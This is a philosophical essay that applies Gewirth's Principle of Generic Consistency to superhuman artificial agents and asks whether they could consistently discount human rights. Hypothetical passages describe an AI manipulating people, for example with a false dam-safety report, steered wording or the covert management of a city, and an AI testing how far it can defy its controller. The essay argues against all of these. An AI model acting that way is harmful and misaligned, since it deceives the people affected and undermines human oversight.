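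Kornai wants a limit on artificial agents that they cannot evade through intelligence. No agent, however intelligent, can square a circle with ruler and compass, because mathematicians have proved it impossible. If the PGC had an equally secure proof, it would bind every agent in the same way. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, have since put Gewirth's argument into a formal logic that a computer can check. They call this a first step towards assessing Kornai's claim. Such a check can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true.

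Kornai says that artificial agents would be at least as autonomous and rational as humans, and perhaps considerably more so, but he uses this only to show that they would be agents. He draws a "bright line" between agents and automata, and does not discuss the principle of proportionality or whether more autonomy would bring greater rights. So he has no direct answer to a superhuman agent that accepts the PGC but says that humans have only a small share of the rights.

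### Less capable is not the same as partial

Suppose a fairground ride admits anyone at least 140 centimetres tall. A man of 170 centimetres fully meets that requirement, even if the basketball player behind him is much taller.

Beyleveld and Pattinson also measure a partial agent against what agency requires rather than against other agents. A three-year-old is a partial agent because she cannot yet do everything agency requires, and she would still be one if there were no adults to compare her with.

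If "partial agent" meant "less capable than whoever is judging", the man in the famine would be an agent compared with his rabbit and a partial agent compared with the superhuman agent. The superhuman agent would also become a partial agent once someone built a more capable one, even if nothing about it had changed.

Humans do not have lesser rights merely because they are far less capable than the superhuman agent. To discount their claims, the agent would have to show either that humans fall below the threshold or that rights keep increasing above it.

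### Raising the threshold

Gewirth counts a being as an agent only if it controls its behaviour by its own unforced choice and knows the relevant circumstances. A superhuman agent could take these conditions very strictly:

1. An agent's choices are informed and unforced.
2. Humans know very little about what their actions will lead to, and biases that they do not notice shape what they choose.
3. So humans do not really choose what they do, and are only partial agents.
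4. By the principle of proportionality, humans have only a share of the generic rights.

This objection is a reconstruction, though part of it comes from one of Gewirth's critics. The sufficiency argument does not answer it directly, because the superhuman agent accepts that all agents have equal rights and denies only that humans are agents.

Ben Zeev objected that "knowledge" and "relevant circumstances" both come in degrees and have no definite borderlines. Gewirth (1982), in *On Rational Agency as the Basis of Moral Equality*, replied that he uses these terms only in the context of particular actions. A woman who posts a birthday card to her sister has to know that the red box is a letterbox and that her sister lives at the address on the envelope, but not how the sorting office works. A superhuman agent might foresee that the card will restart an old family quarrel. The woman would be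 glad to know this, but she posts the card voluntarily without knowing it.

Someone who lacks relevant knowledge is still an agent. Suppose a woman puts her card in a litter bin that a practical joker has painted to look like a letterbox. She does not voluntarily throw the card away, because she does not know that she is doing so. But she still had a purpose, chose a way to achieve it, and can choose again when she finds out.

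If the long-term consequences of an action were always relevant, as the superhuman agent might insist, nobody would act voluntarily, because nobody can foresee them all. Kornai mentions that the inventor of freon could not have foreseen all the effects of releasing this refrigerant, which turned out to damage the ozone layer. A superhuman agent would foresee more, but it would also invent stranger things, and other superhuman agents might respond to them in ways it could not predict.

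Bias is a different problem because it seems to come from inside the person. *Gewirth on Necessary Goods* points out that freedom has a psychological side as well as a social and legal one, and that Gewirth often ignores the difference. A superhuman agent could therefore argue that a bias forces a person's choice as a locked door does. This is true of some conditions. A gambler who cannot stop, even when he wants to and knows the harm it does him, has lost control of that part of his life. But most biases are weaker. A diner may order the second-cheapest wine because the list makes the cheapest seem a stingy choice, but he can change his order if a friend points this out. People discovered these biases by studying themselves, and they often correct for them.

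Inner conflict would also be a risky test for the superhuman agent to use, because it might fail the test itself. Kornai's example of such conflict in humans is thinking "I know I shouldn't, but" when faced with a slice of cheesecake. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone could build an artificial agent that was never in conflict with itself.

Kornai's paper suggests another kind of higher threshold. He doubts that anybody unfamiliar with modern Western philosophy could follow all of Gewirth's argument, and says Attila the Hun would have had trouble with it. The superhuman agent might conclude that only beings able to follow the proof are agents. But the proof concerns what people commit themselves to by acting, and they can make these commitments without knowing it. A shopkeeper who has never studied algebra still contradicts himself if he says that he sold half his eggs and has more left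 than he sold. Similarly, Attila had purposes, and he needed freedom and well-being to achieve them, whether or not he could follow the proof.

Beyleveld and Pattinson give a positive reason for putting the threshold where Gewirth does. They define agents as beings that can direct their actions towards purposes they have chosen, because questions about what one should do arise only for such beings. The diner can ask which wine to order, and the woman can ask whether to write to her sister. A superhuman agent would ask much harder questions and answer them better, but the diner and the woman would still meet the threshold.

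### Would its earlier versions pass?

The superhuman agent can test a stricter threshold for agency by applying it to its own past. Suppose that it began as a program that had its own purposes, but knew about as much as a human and made similar mistakes. Under a threshold that excluded humans, that program would not have been an agent either, and its engineers could have erased its purposes without violating any generic right.

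The superhuman agent might accept that others could have discounted its claims when it was the weaker program. It may find this uncomfortable, especially if it had already worked out the Principle of Generic Consistency by then, but it does not contradict itself. An adult who denies that anyone owed her care as a child does not contradict herself either.

If a superhuman agent keeps improving, a later version will know far more than it does now and will find its present choices ignorant and biased. If an agent has to be as well informed as that later version, the superhuman agent is not an agent yet, and no agent can accept a standard that excludes itself. It could set the threshold somewhere between the human level and its own, but it would need a reason for putting it there. It cannot justify the threshold just by saying that humans know much less than it does, because the later version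 could say the same about it.

These tests are also reconstructions, although they apply Gewirth's own rule that an agent may not deny being an agent. They don't show that every higher threshold is contradictory, because a superhuman agent could pick a level it has already reached and stick to it. That would consistently define some kind of being, but Gewirth's proof doesn't use that definition, since humans also have purposes and need freedom and well-being to achieve them.

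Humans may still be unable to understand some particular decisions, such as the terms of an agreement between two superhuman agents. A human facing such a decision would be like the four-year-old who refuses an operation without knowing what deafness is. Others might then be allowed to decide for that person, within the limits on guardianship, but her claim to well-being would be no weaker.

### Claiming extra weight

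The superhuman agent could instead admit that humans are agents and claim that its own rights count for more:

1. The abilities that make a being an agent come in degrees.
2. The superhuman agent has far more of these abilities than any human.
3. So when it and a human need the same thing equally badly, its claim comes first.

People who do not start from Gewirth's principle take this possibility seriously. *Are superintelligent robots entitled to human rights? (2022)* considers whether such robots' greater psychological capacities would give them a higher moral and legal status than typical adult humans.

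Step 3 does not follow within Gewirth's theory, because the rights depend on having purposes, and all agents equally have purposes. Beyleveld and Pattinson say explicitly that agents do not acquire the rights to a greater extent by having capacities beyond what agency requires. Humans do take abilities into account when they deal with animals, but that is a difficulty only for Gewirth's account of partial agents.

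Greater ability can even reduce what an agent needs from others. *Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023) points out that strong protections against murder might not be central to beings that could restart after a shutdown with little or no loss. Such a being would have the same generic rights as a human, but fewer actions would violate them. For example, switching it off for an hour might be closer to a minor delay than to a killing.

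### An agent that is hard to harm

Beyleveld and Pattinson assume that the PGC applies only to vulnerable agents, so on their view it would not apply to an agent that nobody could harm at all. They reason that moral concern for a being makes sense only if others can deprive it of the conditions of action, and that it makes sense to address a moral requirement to a being only if it is able not to comply.

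The first reason matters here because an agent's claim to rights depends on its being vulnerable. The burglar demands that others leave him alone because they might interfere with him. If nothing could threaten his freedom or well-being, he would have no reason to make the demand, and the proof would not reach a right that he has to extend to others. The PGC would therefore not apply to an invulnerable agent, so such an agent would not be using it to give human claims a low weight.

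An agent that is merely very secure cannot use this exemption. A woman with a steel door and three locks has the same right against burglary as a neighbour whose back door does not shut, and the same duty not to steal from him. Her claim depends on someone being able to harm her, but it does not weaken as the danger shrinks. Kornai thinks no artificial agent could ever be perfectly safe in a material universe, since a large enough burst of gamma rays could always reset part of its memory. A burst is not an agent and cannot violate a right, but other superhuman agents could do the same damage deliberately.

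Gewirth's agent must grant rights to every other agent because his reason for claiming them holds for those agents too. The superhuman agent therefore could not limit rights to its equals on the ground that they can harm it and humans cannot. That argument would be good if rights came from a bargain, because humans would have nothing to offer. But the frail householder has the same rights against the young, strong burglar although she could never hurt him. Beyleveld and Pattinson state the condition without discussing agents that are vulnerable only to one another, so this reply applies Gewirth's proof and is not taken from them.

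### Predicting what humans will do

A superhuman agent might also use its knowledge of humans to deny that they are agents at all:

1. An agent chooses what it does.
2. The superhuman agent can work out what any human will do before she does it, from the state of her brain and her surroundings.
3. So she has nothing left to choose, and is only a complicated automaton.
4. Automata have no generic rights.

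Step 3 does not follow. A husband may know that his wife will order the fish, but she still chooses it. With better knowledge he could predict more of her choices, and they would still be choices. Beyleveld's definition of voluntary behaviour is compatible with determinism, and Kornai also thinks it makes no difference here whether human free will is compatible with determinism or depends on quantum events in the brain.

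Kornai's account of prediction suggests a better reply. He says that one agent can emulate another if it can predict with absolute certainty what the other will do. Such an agent can also find any argument that would convince the other. So a complete prediction of a human includes how she would respond to reasons. The superhuman agent would know, for example, that she will cancel her holiday if someone shows her that the hotel has closed, but not if someone merely shouts at her. Nobody could make a similar prediction about a thermostat. The more the superhuman agent knows about what would persuade humans, the less reason it has to regard them as automata. Kornai does not draw this conclusion himself.

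The superhuman agent might also fail its own test of predictability. Kornai expects artificial agents to seek the fastest possible hardware, so that they can emulate their old selves and use the remaining capacity to improve them. If being predictable rules out agency, an agent whose successor can emulate it was never an agent. The superhuman agent could avoid this result by denying agency only to beings that it can predict, but then a human's status would depend on who happened to be studying her.

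### Does knowing more about brains help?

The superhuman agent could drop the claim about choice and say that it has studied human brains in complete detail and found no sign of a mind. Kornai worries about this danger. He observes that the easiest way to deny opponents their rights has always been to declare them subhuman, and he asks what would stop an artificial agent from declaring that humans are not agents.

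He suggests that humans should treat one another better, because a higher intelligence has little reason to look favourably on a species that lets its own members starve. Doing so might make the superhuman agent like humans more, but it has little to do with whether it recognises them as agents. If moral requirements make sense only for beings that are able to ignore them, the human record of ignoring them is, if anything, evidence of agency.

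He also suggests giving artificial agents a built-in ability to recognise other agents. Primates seem to have something like this in their mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal does something and when it watches another do it. Engineers would have to make the ability so central that the agent could not remove it and would not want to.

Kornai's remaining suggestion was to prove that every agent must assume that whatever looks and acts like an agent is one, "just to be on the safe side". He was not sure how such a proof could work, but Beyleveld and Pattinson had already offered one in 2000 with their argument from precaution.

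On their view, the superhuman agent cannot establish whether humans have minds by studying them. Behaviour and the physical structures that go with it are evidence of a mind only under assumptions that nobody can prove or test without circularity. Even with a complete map of a woman's brain, the superhuman agent could no more know whether she has a mind than the sceptic could know whether her neighbour has one. Precaution therefore requires it to grant humans the generic rights in full.

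This is a strong defence because it doesn't depend on what the superhuman agent discovers. But it relies on a radical scepticism about other minds that most people do not share, and that caused problems in the cases of dogs and earthworms. Beyleveld and Pattinson's precautionary principle applies only "if there is no way of knowing" whether a being has the relevant quality. If behaviour and brains are ordinary, fallible evidence about minds, then it is possible to know something about whether a being has that quality, and a superhuman agent might know more than any human.

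A superhuman agent would probably find a great deal of evidence that humans are agents. It could watch a man compare two jobs, imagine doing each of them, remember that he hates commuting, and turn down the better-paid one. If being an agent consists in doing this kind of thing, the superhuman agent could hardly miss it, and more knowledge would make it more certain that humans are agents.

But if agency also requires some kind of inner experience, the evidence that humans are agents is less clear. People assume that others have experiences partly because other people's bodies and brains are like their own. An artificial agent would be made of quite different material from humans, so this reasoning would give it less support for the same assumption. Kornai similarly says that it is not evident how agents without anything like mirror neurons could recognise humans.

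Even if the superhuman agent thought a woman was very probably an agent, she would lose every conflict in which they both had exactly the same thing to lose, although her claims would keep nearly all their weight. If they both needed the last spare generator to survive, the superhuman agent would always take it. Rejecting Beyleveld and Pattinson's view of other minds therefore makes human rights depend on evidence that the superhuman agent collects and judges itself, even though it has a stake in the outcome.

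### What a demand takes for granted

A superhuman agent that doubts whether humans are agents still has to decide how to deal with them. Beyleveld and Pattinson's sceptic, who doubted everyone, could not claim a right against anyone or argue with anyone. They treat this as a practical difficulty for her, but it can be developed into a reply to an agent that doubts only humans:

1. To claim a right against humans is to hold that they have a duty to respect it.
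2. A being can have a duty only if it can follow reasons for action and is able not to comply.
3. So an agent that claims rights against humans must regard them as able to follow reasons for action.
4. A being that can follow reasons for action, and choose whether to act on them, is an agent.
5. So an agent that claims rights against humans must also grant them the generic rights.

Step 1 is part of Gewirth's account of rights, and steps 2 and 4 follow closely from what Beyleveld and Pattinson say about whom it makes sense to address. Steps 3 and 5 are reconstruction, because Beyleveld and Pattinson do not direct the argument at an agent that accepts that some others have minds but denies that humans do.

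Suppose a town has a contract to supply a superhuman agent with electricity, and one winter the council cuts the supply to heat the hospital. If the agent complains that the council broke its promise, it assumes that the councillors understood the promise, could have kept it, and ought to have done so. It cannot consistently also claim that they are automata. A river that floods a house does not wrong the owner. If humans are like rivers, the agent can build defences against them, but it cannot claim that they owe it anything, and they do not wrong it by switching it off.

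The fourth step is the weakest, because people also make demands of beings they do not regard as agents. A father tells his three-year-old not to hit her brother, and a woman tells her dog to get off the sofa. The superhuman agent might say that it speaks to humans in the same way, to train them. It could then expect of them only what people can reasonably expect of a small child or a dog. Nobody sues a three-year-old for breach of contract or expects her to set her own interests aside for a stranger's. If the superhuman agent holds the councillors to a long contract and blames them for breaking it, it treats them as fully responsible and cannot claim afterwards that they are only partly responsible. The reply therefore works best against an agent that wants a lot from humans.

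Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori propose that humans monitor the thoughts of an artificial agent, and consider whether this violates its privacy. They answer that parents may use a baby monitor, and that the time for privacy will come when the agent can argue cogently that it has a right to it. The argument only has to be cogent, not as good as one its monitors could make. By this standard, a superhuman agent that watched over humans as parents watch a baby would have to stop when humans argued cogently for their rights, as they have done for centuries.

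In the lecture slides *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai (2025) suggests that an agent binds itself to the PGC simply by declaring that it sets its own goals and can reason. He counts humans among those who can make this declaration. A recorded voice could say the same words, so saying them proves little. But a human can also answer questions about her goals, defend them, and give one up when someone shows her that it is impossible.

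The slides also describe Alice, an artificial agent controlled by an experimenter called Eve. Eve can read Alice's thoughts, show her things that are not there, rewrite her memory, and experiment on many copies of her. If Alice wants something that Eve opposes, she can look for helpers, test how far she can defy Eve, or try to convince Eve that she is right. Kornai assumes that Eve also sets her own goals and that logic binds them both. Humans would be in Alice's position if they lived under a superhuman agent. Eve might be able to predict Alice's argument, but that would not refute it or make it any worse.

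### Managing humans without speaking to them

The superhuman agent could avoid the whole reply by making no demands on humans. People manage deer without telling them where to go, by putting up fences, leaving out food in winter, and shooting some when there are too many. They don't blame a deer for jumping a fence or think it has broken an agreement.

A superhuman agent could manage a city in a similar way. It could raise the price of petrol on days when it wanted the roads clear, close a factory so that people moved away from a site it needed, and fill their screens with whatever kept them calm. It would never have to give an order or sign a contract. If inhabitants sabotaged its equipment, it would repair the damage and lock the doors without accusing anyone. Such an agent would claim no rights against humans, so it would not assume that they had duties, and the argument from address would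 not apply to it.

A superhuman agent that discounted human claims would give up any right to complain about what humans did to it. This would be a serious loss for an agent that depended on a town for its electricity, but almost no loss for one that had its own power supply and nothing to fear from anyone in the town. So the argument is weakest when humans are least able to protect themselves in other ways.

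Precaution would still apply if the superhuman agent did not treat humans as agents, because it depends on whether the superhuman agent could do so. An agent that can set a city's petrol prices can also ask the inhabitants what they want. If it accepts Beyleveld and Pattinson's view of other minds, it must grant the inhabitants their full rights even if it has never spoken to them. If it rejects that view, it has to look at the evidence about whether they are agents, and the way it manages them may provide some.

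Deer can be managed with food and fences, but many of the easiest ways to manage people depend on their ability to draw conclusions. Suppose the superhuman agent wants to empty a valley and publishes a false report that the dam above it is unsafe. It expects the inhabitants to read the report, realize that their houses could be flooded, weigh this against the trouble of moving, and decide to leave. It makes no demand of them and does not think they have a duty to leave. But its plan works only if they can follow reasons and act on them, so it cannot consistently carry out the plan and believe that they are not agents.

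## Could humans lose out even if their rights count equally?

Humans could still do badly even if the superhuman agent accepted that every human has the same generic rights as it has, with the same weight. The agent might take over their decisions for their own good, or need the same land and electricity as they do. There might also be a million such agents and only a few humans.

### The farm and the city

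The American bioethicist Daniel Wikler considers the danger of over-protection in "Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement" (2009). He imagines that technology has made some people far more intelligent than the rest, and asks whether the more intelligent could rightly take charge of everyone else.

The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes the passage in which Wikler starts from people with mild intellectual disabilities. On certain farms they do not seem dull to themselves, but they do as soon as they move to the city. Their abilities are the same in both places. More able people have arranged the city to suit themselves, and newcomers who cannot cope with its forms, loans and timetables may come to harm there. So others supervise them and take away some of their rights. Humane governments leave them as much choice as is safe, but nobody thinks that their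 right to run their own lives forbids the rest of us to have cities. Wikler's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether someone is competent to run her own life depends on how demanding her society is.
2. The more able majority may arrange society to suit itself, even if some people can then no longer cope.
3. It may restrict the freedom of those people in order to protect them.
4. A far more intelligent majority would arrange society in ways that ordinary adults could not cope with.
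5. So it could restrict the freedom of ordinary adults in order to protect them.

Wikler asks whether the more intelligent would be within their rights to supervise the rest of us, and answers "In a word: yes." He suspects that this may seem wrong to us only because we would be the ones supervised.

According to *Human Enhancement*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book containing Wikler's chapter, he finds no secure basis for self-determination even if competence has a threshold. With a threshold, people who can manage their lives would not become incompetent because others can manage theirs better. Wikler's likely reason is that the threshold is whatever a person needs to get by, which rises as society becomes more complicated. According to the review, he also thinks that insisting on the right to self-determination might be unfair to more intelligent people, who would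 bear the burden.

*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) answers Wikler by appealing to classical liberalism. According to the paper, classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the freedom of incompetent people, but does not let enhanced people restrict the freedom of ordinary adults. For this reply to succeed, there must be a reason to think that ordinary adults would still be competent in a society that enhanced people had designed.

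Gewirth's theory gives part of an answer. A woman who cannot understand her lease is still an agent with full generic rights, and lacks only the ability to make decisions about the lease. But if her society becomes more complicated every year, she could lose control of one decision after another, until she had very little left to decide despite her equal rights.

### A guardian that created the need for one

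In a city where superhuman agents have replaced ordinary leases with contracts whose terms change every second, a woman who has rented flats without trouble for twenty years could lose her home by taking a minute to answer an offer. One of the agents might then propose to manage her housing. The agent would be correct that she cannot do this alone, and a guardian may decide for a child for the same reason.

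But the woman could manage well before the agents changed the leases. By changing them, they reduced her nonsubtractive well-being, which on Gewirth's view is a harm even before anyone interferes with her. A man who hides his neighbour's glasses cannot then claim the right to read her letters for her. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* uses the term "metaharm" for a related worry, that enhancement might increase the range of circumstances in which others may permissibly harm the unenhanced.

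Gewirth would therefore reject Wikler's second step as it stands, though he need not forbid every change that puts some people at a disadvantage. Online banking has made it hard for some elderly people to manage their money, but few would say banks should never have introduced it. Whether a change is acceptable depends on how much each side would lose. Fast contracts give the agents an additive good, while control over where she lives is part of the woman's freedom. The agents can also have most of what they want without taking that control from her, for example by keeping the old lease available, as a bank might keep a counter open.

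The comparison with children also favours the old lease. A guardian may interfere with a child only as much as the child's protection requires, and a simple contract would protect the woman without anyone deciding for her. Guardianship of a child normally ends as she grows up, but the woman's would never end, and each new invention could extend it. Other people can replace a parent who fails a child, whereas perhaps only another superhuman agent could follow the reasoning of the woman's guardian. She could still judge some of the results, as a patient who knows nothing about surgery can tell whether she can walk afterwards.

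### When the guardian knows better

A superhuman agent could also want to overrule people on matters they understand. The woman plans to leave her job and open a café. The agent has studied the street, the price of coffee and her temperament, and predicts that she will be bankrupt within two years.

It may not stop her. The surgeon could override the four-year-old because the child did not understand the danger to her life and hearing. The woman is a competent adult, and in a bankruptcy she would lose only money and perhaps some pride. Bielby says that freedom ranks above these because it is more central to action. Gewirth wrote that people must be free "to make and perhaps profit from their own mistakes".

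The agent might reply that the woman's choice is not really voluntary, because she does not intend to go bankrupt and so is choosing in ignorance. But the agent can remove that ignorance by telling her what it knows, as the PGC requires. If she hears the forecast and opens the café anyway, her choice is voluntary, though it may be a mistake.

The rule is different when her life is at stake. The agent may hold her back long enough to warn her if she is about to step onto a snow bridge that it knows will collapse. It may not keep her off the mountain for good if she understands the danger and wants to go on.

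How the agent tells her about the café is harder to regulate. If it can predict her reaction to every wording of the forecast, it could pick the one that makes her give up the plan, without saying anything false. Gewirth rules out manipulation, but any wording the agent chooses will influence her. A reasonable test is whether it could tell her how it chose its words without spoiling their effect. If it picked an example because it was clear, she will not mind knowing that. If it mentioned bankruptcy just after asking about her late father because it knew she would be upset, the trick would stop working once she found out.

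### Whose need comes first

Gewirth's right to freedom rules out a good deal of benevolent interference, but the superhuman agent may simply want something that humans also need. In Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth*, his theory has three criteria for conflicts between rights:

- If someone violates other people's rights, they may interfere with hers as far as is necessary to stop her, and the state may punish her in proportion to what she did.
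- Otherwise, the right to whatever is more needed for action comes first.
- Officials may interfere with people's freedom or well-being when institutions that the PGC itself requires depend on it, as when a judge sends a murderer to prison.

The criterion of needfulness settles the most familiar conflicts. Someone who can rescue a drowning child only by ruining his clothes must ruin them, because action depends far more on life than on clothes. In an example of Gewirth's that Bielby cites, one person's right not to be lied to gives way to another's right not to be murdered. How badly someone wants a thing does not affect the ranking, so a superhuman agent could not gain priority by wanting it a million times more intensely than any human.

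If a superhuman agent wanted to build an observatory in a valley where three hundred people grow the food they live on, the villagers would be entitled to keep the land, however important the observatory was to astronomy. The agent would lose an additive good, because it would learn less than it hoped to, but the villagers would starve without the land.

The agent could then offer them equally good fields and houses elsewhere. They would no longer lose a basic good by moving, but they would still lose the homes and farms they have, while the agent would only gain something new. So the agent normally has to persuade them to sell.

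The levels of well-being don't form a strict order, however. Gewirth allows the state to tax wealthy people to pay for poor children's basic education. Education is an additive good and keeping one's property is a nonsubtractive one, so a strict order would forbid the tax. The tax is justified because a poor child's chances of acting successfully depend more on school than a wealthy person's depend on the taxed money.

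This helps humans in some cases and harms them in others. A superhuman agent that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person might complain that cutting its electricity by a tenth would reduce the capacity it already has, while giving that power to a school would only add to the children's capacity. By the reasoning behind the tax, the school should have the power. But the same reasoning might let the agent build its observatory on a meadow that one villager owns and hardly uses. Governments already force people to sell land for hospitals and railways. Humans with equal rights could lose many such cases, as long as they kept what they needed to live and act.

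### Two lives and one generator

Needfulness cannot settle a conflict when both sides need the same thing to go on existing. For example, a town might have only one working generator after a storm. It can run either a man's ventilator or the computer holding the only copy of a superhuman agent, which would be lost for good without power.

If the agent's memory could survive a day without power, the man would come first, since he would lose his life and the agent only a day. But it can't, so both would lose everything. Neither the agent's intelligence nor the man's humanity gives one priority over the other.

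Who already has the generator often does break the tie. The duty to help does not require anyone to give up their own life, so whichever of the two owns the generator, the man or the agent, may keep it running for their own use. Doing so does not treat the other's life as less important.

This rule is fair to both of them, but it favours whoever prepared better, and a superhuman agent would be very good at preparing. It could buy every generator in the town months before the storm. If it stole one from the hospital, the staff could take it back under the criterion about violations of rights. Buying is harder to object to, although the agent would need only one generator to survive and would have to give up the others. In a lasting shortage, even giving up the others might not be enough. In Gewirth's theory, the state exists to secure everyone's generic rights and should act when economic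 conditions threaten them, so it could ration electricity before anyone had to choose between two lives.

### A million agents and a few humans

Rationing becomes harder if there are a million superhuman agents and only a hundred humans. All of them have equal rights, and the superhuman agents might say that their combined claims outweigh the humans' claims.

In the 2026 collection that Düwell and two colleagues edited, Jens Kertscher asks whether a rights-based theory can add people's claims together. He begins with a case that the philosopher John Taureck discussed in 1977. Six people will die without a certain drug. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people would save the five.

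Taureck denied that anyone has to use a drug to save five people rather than one. If the drug belongs to the one, whom he calls David, David may take it himself, and nobody can require him to die so that the others may live. Taureck inferred that another owner who knew and liked David could also give it to him. In his view, there is nobody for whom five deaths would be five times as bad as one, because each of the five would lose only his own life. He thought an owner with no preference should toss a coin to give all six the same chance. Kertscher notes that the step from what David may do to what somebody else may do for him needs more justification than Taureck offers.

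Klaus Steigleder agrees that rights do not add up, but he thinks rescuers should save as many people as they can, so he would save the five. On Kertscher's account, he relies on a difference between two points of view. People usually deal with one another as participants who make claims on each other, and from that point of view nobody may add up their claims. But a passer-by who comes upon an accident is more like an observer, because her own rights are not at stake and none of the injured has a special claim on her. Saving the greater number then takes best account of each person's absolute value. She adds up the value of the people, not their rights, so the person she leaves behind suffers a terrible loss but no injustice.

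Kertscher thinks Steigleder still has to explain when an agent must take the observer's point of view and what the observer adds up. If absolute value means only that nobody can weigh a person against anything else, it gives no total. To get a total, Steigleder needs each person's survival to be good without being good for anybody in particular, but Taureck's argument assumes that nothing is good in that way. On this view, a knife can be good for cutting and sleep can be good for a patient, but it makes no sense to call something simply good.

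The dispute matters less when the stakes are unequal. Suppose a million agents could each think slightly faster by cooling their computers with a hundred islanders' only drinking water. Taureck and Steigleder would both leave the water to the islanders, because each islander's claim is stronger than any single agent's, and a million weak claims do not combine into a strong one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about Gewirth's defence of taxation. The claims of the poor come first because of what they need the money for, not because there are usually more poor people than rich ones.

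Humans are in more danger when both sides have the same thing at stake. Suppose a relief ship can bring fuel to a data centre where a million agents will otherwise perish, or water to the hundred islanders, but can't reach both in time. Taurek would have the captain toss a coin. Steigleder's rule requires her to save the agents, even though she counts every islander as the equal of every agent.

In a shipwreck, a small group of humans already risks being left behind so that rescuers can save a larger one. But someone in the smaller group in one disaster may be in the larger group in the next, so a rule of saving the greater number improves everyone's chances of rescue beforehand. If humans were always outnumbered by nonhuman agents, they would lose every time and gain nothing from the rule.

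### What numbers cannot justify

Steigleder's rule applies only to an observer who owes nothing special to either side. The million agents are parties to the conflict, so if the islanders own the water and need it to live, the agents cannot justify taking it by their greater numbers, just as the five could not justify taking David's drug that way.

The rule also concerns whom to rescue, and does not permit killing. Gewirth discusses a lawyer called Abrams, whom terrorists order to torture his mother to death in public. If he refuses, they will use nuclear weapons on his city. Gewirth says that Abrams must refuse. The terrorists' own free decision would come between his refusal and the deaths, so they, not he, would be responsible for them. By this reasoning, a superhuman agent would not be permitted to torture one human to death to stop terrorists from destroying a million agents.

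This argument does not help if the danger comes from nature, because nobody decides to cause a solar storm. If the million agents could survive one only by cutting off the power that keeps a few humans alive, Gewirth would have to rely on the humans' right not to be killed. Bielby calls an innocent agent's right to life the clearest absolute right in Gewirth's theory, so the agents would still not be permitted to kill the humans. Many people would want an exception when the numbers are this large, as they would if everyone involved were human.

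Artificial agents raise a further problem because they might be able to copy themselves. An agent that expected a shortage could make a million copies in an afternoon, so the captain of the relief ship would find a million and one agents in the data centre. If each copy has purposes of its own, it has full generic rights, and it is not to blame for how it came to exist. The captain therefore cannot fairly ignore the copies, but counting them would let the original agent decide in advance who is rescued.

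The best time to prevent this is before anyone makes the copies. Copying oneself is an exercise of freedom, but freedom gives way when it threatens other agents' lives. Gewirth's criterion about institutions would also support a law limiting new agents to the number that the power supply can safely sustain. The law would have to apply to both humans and artificial agents, although it would rarely affect humans because they take years to raise a child.

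If a million agents and a hundred humans shared a state, with one vote each, the humans would also lose every vote on which the two groups disagreed. Bielby says social rules are valid under the PGC only if they uphold the equal freedom and well-being of all agents, so the majority could not vote to take the islanders' water. It could still choose the taxes, the working hours and the language of the courts. Wikler's city, in which ordinary adults cannot manage without a guardian, might come about through a long series of such votes, none of which violated anyone's rights by itself.

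### What a very capable agent would owe humans

Equal rights can also strongly favour humans, because the PGC requires an agent to help those who cannot help themselves, unless the agent would lose something about as necessary for action as what they lack. A doctor need not give up her own life to save a patient's, but she can't refuse to treat him just to avoid missing a concert.

A superhuman agent could seldom claim that helping others required too great a sacrifice. If it could design a highly effective malaria vaccine in an afternoon, it would owe that vaccine to the people who would otherwise die of malaria, because it would give up so little to save them. No human scientist has the same duty, since none could do this. Greater ability therefore brings greater duties, but no greater rights.

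This could be very demanding. As long as anyone lacked food or medicine, the agent would have a reason to put off its observatory. Gewirth's theory sets a limit, because the agent has a right to freedom too. If it had to spend its whole existence on other people's emergencies, it would lose control of its own life, which is a significant loss. For humans, Gewirth spreads the burden by having the state collect taxes and organise the help. Several superhuman agents could share the work in the same way. A single one would have nobody of similar ability to share it with, though it would also get through the work much faster.

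Humans could not ask for everything they wanted. In *The Community of Rights* Gewirth says that people must provide for themselves where they can before they turn to others. Even then, the agent would owe them only goods they need for action, such as food, housing and education, and not luxuries.

The wrong kind of help can leave people worse off. Gewirth objected to making the poor live permanently on welfare payments because he thought it damaged their autonomy and self-esteem. He wanted the state to give them education and work, and he wanted workers to own the firms that employed them. By this standard, a superhuman agent that met every human need but left people with nothing to do would fail in its duty.

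Gewirth thought that work supports self-respect because workers make things that other people value enough to pay for. If superhuman agents made everything better and more cheaply, they could give people jobs only by pretending to need them, and people would probably notice. The agents could leave humans some tasks, such as teaching their own children, and some customers might prefer a human cook. But it is doubtful that this would give most people the productive role Gewirth had in mind.

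Humans could also turn the help down. Sven Ove Hansson, writing in the collection that Düwell co-edited, distinguishes rights that others must fulfil whatever the holder says from rights that the holder has to claim or can give up. In old-fashioned medicine, doctors fulfilled patients' right to treatment without consulting them. Hansson thinks this makes sense for an unconscious patient but is problematic for anyone who can be asked. A superhuman agent with a vaccine would therefore have to offer it to a competent adult, tell her honestly how likely she was to die without it, and accept a refusal.
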